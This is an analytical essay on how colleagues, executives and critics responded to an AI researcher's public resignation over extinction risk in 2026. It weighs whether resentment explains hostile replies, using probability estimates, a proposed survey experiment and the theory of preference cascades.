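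Out of 100 hostile replies, 20 come from resentment, and 12 of those attack the leaver's motives. The other 80 come from disagreement, rivalry and so on, and 24 of those attack the leaver's motives too. That makes 36 motive attacks, of which 12 come from resentment:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

So one motive attack in a reply raises the probability of resentment from one in five to one in three, but the reply still probably has another explanation. If the reply contains no motive attack, the probability falls to one in eight.

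The probability that a motive attack comes from resentment depends heavily on who is replying. If resentment drives only 5 percent of hostile replies from people outside the industry, a motive attack from one of them raises the probability to about 10 percent. If resentment drives half of the hostile replies from people who did the same job, the same attack raises the probability to two in three.

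The estimate also depends on how often people who feel no resentment attack motives. Such attacks may work well, so 30 percent could be too low. At 50 percent, a motive attack would raise the probability of resentment from 20 percent to only 23 percent. The rate among resentful people is also uncertain, because Monin thought a rebel's motives would be hard to question when he had taken an obviously principled stand.

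Several attacks from one person shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence. If Martin calls Ruth a puppet on Monday, he will probably do it again on Tuesday whatever his reason, so Tuesday's post adds almost no evidence about what that reason is.

### A study that could settle it

A survey experiment could test the theory directly on AI company staff. Half the participants would work at the companies and half would be outsiders. Each would read one of two versions, chosen at random, of a story about an invented researcher who has come to doubt that her work is safe. In one version she resigns over her doubts, and in the other she keeps her job. This would make four groups.

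Participants would then answer Monin's three liking questions, about working with her, being her friend and respecting her. They should rate her morality separately, as participants did in the replication Reinhart describes, because someone may admire her and still not want to share an office with her. They should also say what they think of her motives and whether they think her worries about safety are correct. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell resentment from disagreement.

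The theory predicts an interaction, in which staff prefer the stayer to the leaver by more than outsiders do. Outsiders may even prefer the leaver. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' preferences, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual ratings). The estimate of δ combines four averages, one for each cell, so with n people per cell its standard error (how far it typically strays by chance) is 2/√n.

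To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 31.4 / δ²

| Size of the interaction (δ) | People per cell | AI company staff needed | Total participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, roughly the gap in Monin and colleagues' Study 3 | 41 | 82 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 252 | 504 |
| 0.44, half the Study 3 gap | 163 | 326 | 652 |
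| 0.25 | 503 | 1,006 | 2,012 |

Planning for 0.5 seems reasonable, since replications in psychology tend to find about half the original effect. Finding 252 AI company employees would be hard, but outsiders are easy to recruit online, and the cells needn't be equal in size. With 1,000 outsiders in each of their two cells, the researchers would get the same precision from about 67 employees in each of the other two, or about 134 in total.

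Even a clear interaction wouldn't prove that guilt caused it, because experimenters can't randomly assign people to work at an AI company. Employees know more about AI than most outsiders and probably feel more loyal to the industry. The best remedy is to add a third version, in which the researcher leaves to look after a sick parent. Staff who punish departures in general should rate her lower too, while staff who feel judged should rate only the researcher who left on principle lower. This would give the study six cells. Comparing staff who train models with staff who don't would help address the remaining differences, such as knowledge of AI.

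The main obstacle to a study is access to current employees. The companies control their staff lists and have little to gain from cooperating. A finding that employees despise people who quit over safety would look bad, and a finding that employees admire those people might look worse to investors. Researchers could recruit without the companies' consent, perhaps among those who signed the July petition, but people who have publicly asked for a slower pace probably think unusually well of those who quit over safety. Former employees are easier to reach, but many of them left on principle themselves.

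Keeping answers anonymous is almost as difficult. If staff think their employer might see their answers, they may disparage the leaver to look loyal, or praise her to look open-minded. Details such as job, length of service and office could identify someone on a small team. An independent organisation could run the survey, record jobs only in broad categories and publish results only for several companies together. Even so, some employees will fear that answering breaks a confidentiality agreement, and those who take part may be those with the least to hide.

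Using an invented researcher reduces that fear, because nobody has to discuss a real colleague or project. But since September 2026, many staff who read about a researcher resigning over safety will probably think of Coxon. The survey should end by asking whether they had a real person in mind and, if so, whether they already liked that person.

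## What colleagues who stayed have said

Among the people who kept doing the work Coxon condemned, most of those who responded publicly supported him, although the theory predicts that this group would resent him most. The news site Zeteo listed eight people in AI who echoed his warning within 72 hours. Six of them still worked at a frontier lab: Evan Hubinger, Drake Thomas and Anna Wang at Anthropic, Marcus Williams and Jason Wolfe at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whom Zeteo did not list, was a seventh.

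Zeteo, Axios and TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) all collected such replies, and none quotes a current employee who belittled Coxon. Reporters like conflict, so they would probably have quoted such a colleague if they had found one. But seven people are a tiny share of the staff of three large companies, and we know little about what the rest thought.

### What the employees wrote

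Judging by the ID numbers of their posts on X, Hubinger replied about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post, and Marks about six hours after it. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, but wrote that he thought the risk from today's models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

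Hubinger leads the team that works on that problem, so he was admitting a shortcoming that is partly his own. People protecting their self-image seldom do that. The admission may have been easier than it seems, though, because he could say the same of every other company.

Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, he added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Coxon's exit raised the question of why those who stayed carry on, and Marks cited both commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers are racing them. He said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes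 to make the worst outcomes less likely.

The other replies are harder to assess because most readers saw them through Zeteo's sarcastic comments. Wolfe apparently accepted that extinction was possible but said he was "heartened" by one of the companies building the technology. Thomas, who had said he respected Coxon's decision, seems to have written that he and his colleagues would burn their equity to the ground. Coxon had just given up equity at Anthropic, so Thomas may have been responding to the accusation that people stay for the money, though nobody had made it to him directly. Kirsch wondered whether his post would get him into more trouble.

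Zeteo mocked the colleagues who supported Coxon, asking what had taken them so long and telling Hubinger that making a plan was his job. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that other sceptics thought anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Colleagues who stay but agree with someone who left invite the charge of hypocrisy. They could avoid it by keeping quiet or calling the danger exaggerated, so their support for Coxon was probably sincere.

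None of the seven, however, is known to do pretraining, the job Coxon left. Hubinger, Marks and Williams all work on making AI safer. Thomas, Wang and Wolfe appear in Zeteo's list only as "technical staff", a title that AI companies give to many kinds of researchers and engineers. The reactions of people who do pretraining matter most to the theory, but nobody seems to have replied in public while identifying themselves as one of them.

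Joe Benton's support shows how a recent colleague reacted, since he had left Anthropic before Coxon did. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, says that Benton left after Coxon, but only his explanation came after Coxon's exit. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says he had meant to write about his decision at some point and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He also said that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. That is awkward for former colleagues who stay because they think Anthropic is more careful.

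### Agreeing about the danger and agreeing about leaving

Coxon said AI could soon kill everyone. He proposed a coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models, and he quit. Most of his colleagues accepted his claim about the risk without accepting his proposal or his decision to quit.

| Who | Position | On the danger | On staying or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | Over 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | Said Anthropic was trying its best |
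| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team, Anthropic | Extinction possible within a few years | Stays in the hope of reducing the risk |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Echoed the warning | Respected Coxon's decision to abstain |
| Marcus Williams | Safety oversight, OpenAI | Echoed the warning | No view reported |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Extinction possible | Apparently "heartened" by one company |
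| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Agreed more than he disagreed | Said Coxon had not been criticising Anthropic |

Thomas came closest to endorsing the resignation, but even he didn't say that others should follow. A colleague can respect someone's decision to resign on principle and still think the lab's work is right.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, treats Coxon and Hubinger as having faced the same reasoning and reached different conclusions. Both believe the danger is real and understand the argument that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger decided this was a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon did not. Benton left the company to evaluate AI systems from outside, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

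These replies are limited evidence about resentment, because someone can agree with everything a colleague writes about AI and still think he was showing off by writing it on his last day. Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" doesn't address any of Monin's three questions about liking the rebel, which covered work, friendship and respect. Only Thomas said anything about respect, and none of the quoted replies mentions wanting to work with Coxon again.

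### What the companies said

Anthropic's leaders were friendly too. In an interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper on the Saturday after the resignation, Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. By his account, Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and "wasn't calling out to us", but was objecting to how fast the whole industry was moving.

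Amodei's account of Coxon's message is only half right, because it keeps the parts that describe a shared predicament and leaves out the accusation. Coxon did write that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, and he blamed the race for much of their behaviour. But in the first post of his thread he also wrote that neither Anthropic nor the other company was acting responsibly.

If Amodei felt accused, he still had no need to think badly of Coxon, because on his account Coxon had never accused him. The experiments didn't give participants this option, since the rebel in the line-up study wrote that the task they had just done was biased. But Amodei was also about to take his company public, and any chief executive in that position would prefer the kinder reading. His remark therefore doesn't show whether he felt guilty or was just handling the interview well.

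Amodei disagreed with Coxon about what to do. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compares their proposals. Coxon thought the answer might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei, in an essay published the day before his CNN interview aired, wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei told Cooper that if responsible companies go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". Coxon had rejected this argument by resigning. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement required no sacrifice from him and changed nothing. That is too harsh, because a chief executive who publicly accepts a former employee's warning makes it harder for his managers to punish the next person who gives one.

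The company's formal response was much blander. paddo reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI, Coxon's earlier employer, declined to comment to three outlets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did write that the moment called for "extreme caution". Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. His post doesn't seem to have mentioned Coxon.

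### How staff responded to earlier resignations

paddo also claims that earlier resignations met with silence from inside the companies. That isn't quite true of Jan Leike's. When Leike wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, Altman replied on X that he was sad to see him go and that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer defence of its record. Amodei's response to Coxon followed much the same pattern, in which the head of the company praises the leaver, concedes the general point and defends the company on the particulars.

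By contrast, most of the ordinary OpenAI staff who publicly agreed with the critics in 2024 were leaving themselves. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists eight people who left OpenAI that year citing worries about safety or the company's conduct. Gretchen Krueger resigned two days before Leike and wrote that she shared others' concerns and had further ones of her own. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April because he had lost confidence in the leadership. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, so that he could speak freely.

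In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. At that time, then, OpenAI employees who sympathised with colleagues who had left had good reason to keep quiet, and an outsider counting public posts would have underestimated their sympathy.

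The position had changed a good deal two years later, in July 2026, when employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Published signature counts range from more than 1,000 to more than 1,300, probably because people kept signing. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports that Marks attached the letter to his reply to Coxon.

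The 2024 signers wanted protection from their employers, whereas the much larger group who signed in 2026 wanted governments to do something that would bind every company at once. Some of their own bosses had also signed the 2026 letter, and an Anthropic researcher who added his name was not defying anyone at Anthropic. The 2026 letter is good evidence that many stayers were worried about the pace of AI, but not that they would stand up to their managers.

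The press reported little of what colleagues thought of Mrinank Sharma's and Zoë Hitzig's resignations in February 2026. El Observador notes that Sharma wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no concrete example, so colleagues could hardly confirm or deny it. Hitzig's complaint about advertising didn't concern most of her colleagues. When Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, a spokesperson confirmed her departure.

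The lack of hostile replies is weaker evidence in these cases than in Coxon's. Far fewer people read the earlier posts, so journalists had less reason to collect colleagues' comments on them. An irritated remark under Sharma's letter could easily have gone unreported.

### Why so little hostility is visible

At least five explanations could account for the friendly replies to Coxon. They make different predictions about what else we should find.

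| Explanation | What else we should find | What we do find |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers already shared his view | Warm replies from people who were already worried, cooler ones from those who weren't | The repliers with known roles mostly work on safety |
| Agreeing relieves the reproach | Supporters explain why they stay, or say he was criticising someone else | Marks explained why he stays; Amodei said Coxon wasn't criticising Anthropic |
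| Hostility stays in private channels | Leaked messages, anonymous insults, leavers who complain of cold treatment | The coverage of Coxon reports none |
| Only sympathisers post | Silence from most staff, especially those in pretraining | Seven repliers, none known to do pretraining |
| The theory is weak | Pretraining staff like Coxon as much as outsiders do, even in anonymous answers | Nobody has asked them |

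The first explanation has the most support. Over a thousand lab employees had signed the July letter before Coxon said anything, and Axios had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies who had sounded increasingly alarmed for months. It also fits the Dutch essay experiments, in which people who shared a refuser's values thought well of him. If this explanation is right, OpenAI staff should be more irritated, since Coxon thought many of them had not taken the risks to heart. The only OpenAI replies on record are friendly, but they come from two or three people, too few to represent the company.

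The second explanation is that agreement is itself a defence. A researcher who feels a pang of guilt on reading Coxon's thread can reply that Coxon is right, that everyone inside is terrified, and that he is staying to help. This puts him among the people sounding the alarm, so the accusation seems to be about somebody else. In a loosely similar result, Minson and Monin found that meat-eaters who had no chance to criticise vegetarians defended eating meat a little more strongly. Marks's explanation of why he stays could be a defence of this kind.

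A colleague's explanation for staying could also be an honest answer to an obvious question. Anyone who says that his employer's product might kill everyone will have to explain why he still works there, whether or not he feels bad about it. The posts don't show whether stayers who explain themselves feel better afterwards, or whether those who agreed with Coxon publicly think less of him in private than those who said nothing. We would need to know both to tell the two possibilities apart.

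The third explanation, that the hostility is private, is the hardest to test. Internal chat messages sometimes leak, and reporters had good reason to look for them after such a famous resignation. Each month without a leak makes widespread private hostility slightly less likely, but hostility within a few teams could easily go unnoticed.

The fourth explanation matters more than it may seem to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 300 employees admire Coxon, 300 resent him and the rest don't much care. If 2 percent of the admirers post about it, we should expect about six friendly posts. If the resentful people are much shyer and only 0.1 percent of them post, we should expect 0.3 hostile ones, and the chance of seeing none at all is:

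(1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 0.74

So the public record could easily look as it does even if half of the staff with strong feelings resented him. If resentful colleagues were as willing to post as admirers, the chance of seeing no hostile post would be about 0.2 percent (0.98^300). How much we can conclude from the silence depends on how reluctant resentful colleagues are to post.

Colleagues who disapproved of Coxon had reasons to keep quiet. A pretraining researcher who attacked him would look as if he was protecting his salary, while a safety researcher who supported him would look brave. After Amodei's interview, an Anthropic employee who sneered at Coxon would also have been contradicting his chief executive. But early on, supporting Coxon was risky too. Hubinger and Marks posted on the first night, before they could have known what Amodei would say on television, and they might have expected some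 trouble for it.

The fifth explanation is that the theory is wrong, or that the effect is too small to notice outside a laboratory. Holubar's replication suggested that people dislike moral rebels about half as much as the original study implied. Dislike that mild might not lead to any insulting posts, and might show up only when a colleague doesn't send a farewell message. The friendly replies are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that stayers lash out at leavers than against the milder effect that the experiments support.

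The first and fourth explanations together seem sufficient. Many people at Anthropic shared Coxon's fears, and those who shared them most were the ones who wrote. The second explanation may well apply to some of them too, including Amodei.

### Hidden preferences

Another explanation for the replies is that colleagues had agreed with Coxon all along and had been waiting for someone else to go first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", according to paddo. The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it after 1989 to explain why the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

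Kuran argues that people often misstate what they want when honesty would hurt them, which he calls preference falsification. How much it would hurt them depends on how many others are being honest. The first person to criticise a regime may go to prison, but the police can't arrest a crowd of a million. So each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before he will.

Imagine ten researchers who all privately think their company should slow down. Their thresholds are:

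0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first researcher speaks up without waiting for anyone else. The next two would each speak up after hearing two others, but they have heard only one, so they stay silent, and so does everyone else. A journalist who visits the company finds one unhappy employee and nine who seem content.

Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly bolder, perhaps because she has been offered another job, and her threshold falls to 1:

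0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

After the first researcher speaks, a second does too. That is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. A journalist who returns a week later will think that many of them have changed their minds about the company, when none has and only one became any braver.

Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press and admitted them in private. He rejects the label of whistleblower because, in his view, he only said publicly what AI researchers say to one another, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Amodei told CBS that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Kirsch's remark about getting into trouble, made in reply to Coxon, suggests that he thought speaking out was risky. Benton said that Coxon's post had prompted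 his own, although he had already left and had planned to explain himself anyway.

The order of the first replies also fits. Hubinger, who is senior, replied within an hour and a half. Marks wrote his longer post several hours later, when he could have seen that a colleague had already replied. But he may just have read the thread later in the evening or taken longer to write.

The main difficulty is that much of this was never hidden. Olson points out in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that people have known for years that Anthropic's leaders think AI could wipe out humanity. In June the company had published its view that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, though it worried that less cautious developers might catch up. Goedecke traces the same fears in researchers' writing back to the mid-2000s. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical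 machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. Employees who in July had signed a public letter about the pace of AI were not hiding their worry about it in September.

The main changes in September were how plainly people spoke and who was listening. You could comfortably sign a careful letter to the government alongside a thousand others and still need others to join you before telling millions of strangers, under your own name, that your work might kill their children. On this view, the cascade revealed a willingness to speak bluntly, and the opinions were already known to anyone who had been paying attention.

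Lichtenberg prefers a related idea, the availability cascade, which Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. People's beliefs change, whereas in a preference cascade they only become more honest about beliefs they already had. The availability cascade might describe what happened among the public, but it is a poor explanation for Hubinger, who had heard about extinction before.

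A preference cascade would also make friendly replies a less reliable sign of affection. If each colleague who agreed with Coxon made it easier for others to agree, disagreeing became harder, and some people who thought he was being melodramatic may have said nothing. Kuran's theory applies to them too, since people can falsify their preferences in either direction. Someone who had resented Coxon from the start would have found it especially hard to admit in September 2026.

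Some of Coxon's colleagues may also privately think they ought to quit. The replies show fear of AI and a wish to go more slowly, but not how many people at Anthropic or OpenAI think they should leave. If many do, each resignation makes the next one easier, and the evidence would be a run of departures like the one at OpenAI in 2024. Those who think they ought to quit but stay are also the most likely to feel accused by Coxon. They would have particular reason not to post about him, because an honest post would have to include their doubts about themselves.

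## What rival executives, investors and commentators have said

Several prominent people outside Anthropic, who had less reason than Coxon's colleagues to watch their words, openly doubted him. Most claimed or hinted that somebody had staged the resignation. Others thought that warnings like his help the AI companies, or that he didn't know enough to issue one. Few of these critics build frontier models, so under the theory most of them have little reason to feel accused.

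### The claim that somebody staged it

The day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Musk wrote "Seems like a setup" under a post about how briefly Coxon had worked there. When another user pointed out that Coxon's thread had reached 120 million views, Musk replied that he didn't think this had ever happened to a new account with almost no previous activity, according to Infobae. After Tim Sweeney's remark about choreography, Musk added that the thread was only the spark for the psychological operation he suspected.

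Coxon sent Musk a selfie and wrote that he was real and believed what he had said. He added that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if Musk hadn't fired them. This rules out a fake account, but Coxon could have been sincere and still had help.

Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative think tank Capital Research, wrote a post suggesting there was a sophisticated campaign on behalf of the Democrats. Infobae notes that he had no conclusive evidence. Bill Ackman shared the post with the word "Interesting". He did not endorse the theory, though he presumably wanted his followers to take it seriously.

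David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March, wrote that Anthropic's stock market listing should wait until someone had investigated the claims of this "whistleblower" (his quotation marks), Ámbito reports. On the podcast All-In, which he hosts with three other investors, he suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave like this. In the Amuse on X column *Follow the Power*, the political writer Alexander Muse defends most of what Sacks said on the podcast but treats this suggestion as an unproven allegation. Muse adds that Sacks was ready to question Coxon on the show, but Coxon cancelled that morning.

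The shares Coxon gave up don't show whether Sacks was right. If Coxon had planned his exit from the start, he could have waited two more months and kept them. But a planner might also have thought that giving them up would make him more credible, and ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* observes that the sacrifice made a simple attack on his motives harder. He might also have wanted to speak before the listing, since Anthropic's prospectus was due about three weeks later, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*.

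### Checking the charges

Much of the suspicion began with how little time Coxon had spent at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put it at "about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Four months is better supported. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports, citing the Washington Post, that he started in May 2026, and the Free Press Journal reports, citing Axios, that staff must stay six months before their stock vests. Coxon said he had about two months to go, which fits a start in May and an exit in early September. After only six weeks, he would have had more than four months left.

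Four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, so Coxon is a weak witness about Anthropic in particular. But he mostly criticised a race between companies, and he had worked on pretraining for three years.

*AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, also uses his short stay against him, arguing that he had "no financial skin in the game" at Anthropic because none of his equity had vested. This is a strange criticism, since he knew when he left that he would have had a large financial stake after two more months. Researchers who quit after several years are open to the opposite complaint, that they waited until they were rich.

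The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 pm Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread, according to Muse. Muse infers that somebody had briefed the paper in advance, and he must be right. Coxon also gave the Journal an interview. The announcement was therefore planned, but people who resign in public often plan how they announce it. Zoë Hitzig, for example, must have arranged her New York Times essay with the paper's editors. Coxon never claimed to have acted on impulse. He told CNN that he had drafted the thread in a Google Doc with a friend and asked others to repost it so that it would go "a bit viral".

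The early reposts came largely from people who campaign on AI safety. Muse, relying on Thayer, says that the first three people to share the thread with a comment did so within 15 minutes:

- Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation
- Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and had himself resigned from OpenAI on principle in 2024

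Sacks was right that the message first spread through an existing network of advocates. Coxon says he asked about ten people to share the post. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* reports that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who spread his statements.

The network doesn't explain how far the message went. Kokotajlo had about 50,000 followers, and the thread got more than 90 million views in its first 24 hours. If every follower had seen it once, they would account for only one view in 1,800. Early reposts may also have led X's recommendation system to show the thread to more people, so Coxon's friends could have mattered more than their follower counts suggest. Musk owns X and could check this more easily than almost anyone, but he published no data.

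Muse also looks at funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. It also recommended $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford's organisation is the AI Policy Network, and Muse doesn't explain how the two are connected. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so he helped to fund both the company Coxon left and some of the people who promoted Coxon's exit.

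These grants went to the people who reposted Coxon, and Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The only money he traces to Coxon himself is a scholarship of roughly $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Coxon had also held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a political technology network. Both suggest he moved in circles that worry about AI before he worked at either company. Somebody may have groomed him for the role, or he may have been worried for years, and Muse admits that the scholarship and the fellowship "fit either story".

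### The public relations firm

On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his thread, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. On the same day, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing. Coxon replied, "Not at all."

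Coxon told the Washington Post, more narrowly, that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it. The email is dated the day after the post, so it doesn't contradict this. But RedState points out that Baier had asked a broader question, and if the firm was already working for Coxon by then, his answer was at best misleading. A more innocent explanation is that a publicist had offered to handle the many requests and Coxon didn't think of that as help with his whistleblowing. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires.

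Pirate Wires also reported that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares to run alongside Coxon's announcement. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. If the report is correct, someone told the firm about the announcement beforehand, possibly Coxon or one of the people he had asked for advice.

The firm has worked for MIRI and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so it had its own reasons to promote the story. But it has also worked for Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has criticised the focus on extinction, so not all its clients share Coxon's fears.

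All this gives reason to doubt Coxon's account of his publicity, but not much reason to doubt that he believes what he wrote. Asianet Newsable notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't challenge his claims about the risk from AI.

### Whether fear is good for business

Jason Calacanis, one of Sacks's co-hosts, asked whether Anthropic was following a playbook for regulatory capture, or whether everyone there was seeing something that made catastrophe look more likely. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Calacanis took Coxon's colleagues seriously by raising the second possibility.

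Muse develops the first half by arguing that a large company can afford hundreds of lawyers to comply with a licensing system, while a start-up or a university laboratory can't. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would suffer most. They can't monitor or recall copies, so any rule requiring them to do so would exclude them. Sacks said that "the ultimate target is open source", meaning these freely available models.

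This is a serious argument about regulation, and it could be correct even if Coxon is completely honest. Muse writes that "sincerity is not the test" and accepts that many of the researchers are probably sincere, a concession that someone who mainly wanted to put Coxon down would be unlikely to make.

Kat Tenbarge, who writes a feminist newsletter about media and politics, similarly calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. She argues that the public, meanwhile, is left frightened and living with the harms AI already does, including pollution, disinformation and fake nude images.

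Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Even Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, despite its mocking headline, accepts that he doesn't stand to profit from the tour. His answer is incomplete because he still owns equity in OpenAI, whose shares should also rise if frightening people makes AI companies more valuable. But he called OpenAI irresponsible and asked for a slowdown, and neither is an obvious way to raise its share price.

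Tenbarge's argument holds even if Coxon doesn't profit, since a company can benefit from an employee's honest fear. But Anthropic was about to ask investors for money, and Hubinger had just publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Some investors may take that as proof that the product is powerful, and others as a reason not to buy the shares. The people who call these warnings hype don't seem to have measured which reaction is more common.

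### Doubts about his expertise and his evidence

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, apologised and then said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, as Kleine Zeitung reports in German.

Delangue is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the end of humanity, but his comparison is unfair to Coxon. An air-conditioning technician learns nothing about the atmosphere at work, whereas a pretraining researcher sees how quickly new models are improving, which is relevant to the forecast. The comparison also doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who study how to control AI and said much the same as Coxon. Delangue may have a business motive too, since Hugging Face hosts the kind of open models that Muse expects new rules to exclude. Still, he questioned Coxon's knowledge without questioning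 his honesty.

Other critics wanted evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and of giving no specific instances of negligence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, quotes Lorenz with approval and says Coxon could have identified a project to shut down, published emails, proposed a law or named a leader who should resign, but did none of these.

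Sacks asked a similar question on All-In, and Muse supports him by citing Coxon's interview in WIRED. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon said, "No, not yet." Critics can reasonably ask how this fits with his thread, where he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

The Bulgarian article *Все едно Хитлер пръв да се сдобие с атомната бомба* reports Coxon's explanation from the same interview. He thinks the problem is structural, because a faster race would inevitably put more pressure on companies to compromise. He can therefore consistently call a company irresponsible for taking part in the race even if it keeps all its own safety rules. Someone with that complaint has no secret documents to publish, so the demand for proof is a better fit for a whistleblower than for a moral objector like him.

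Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no remedy is partly right. He proposed coordination and perhaps a temporary ban, but left others to work out who would impose them and how. She also described a friend, an arts reporter, who asked her what to do about the apocalypse after Coxon raised the fear without suggesting anything the friend could do.

Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, is the clearest example of someone who disagreed without hostility. According to Infobae, he agreed on an NBC panel that the companies had been reckless but disputed the conclusion that Coxon's supporters draw from the recent incidents. The theory of do-gooder derogation doesn't have to account for his reply, which would be hard to explain as resentment.

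### Who had something to feel guilty about

If resentment lay behind the hostile replies, the harshest should come from people who do what Coxon condemned.

| Person | Position | Main objection | Builds frontier models? | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Owner of xAI and X | Somebody staged it | Yes | Competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power |
| Tim Sweeney | Head of Epic Games | Somebody staged it | No | None obvious |
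| Parker Thayer | Researcher, Capital Research | A campaign to help Democrats | No | Partisan politics |
| Bill Ackman | Hedge fund manager | Shared Thayer's claim | No | Politics, perhaps investments |
| David Sacks | Investor, former Trump adviser | Planned exit, no disclosure | No | Opposes the regulation Coxon's supporters want |
| Jason Calacanis | Investor | May serve regulatory capture | No | Perhaps investments |
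| Clément Delangue | Head of Hugging Face | Lacks expertise | No | His company hosts open models |
| Kat Tenbarge | Journalist | Warnings serve the industry | No | Distrust of AI companies |

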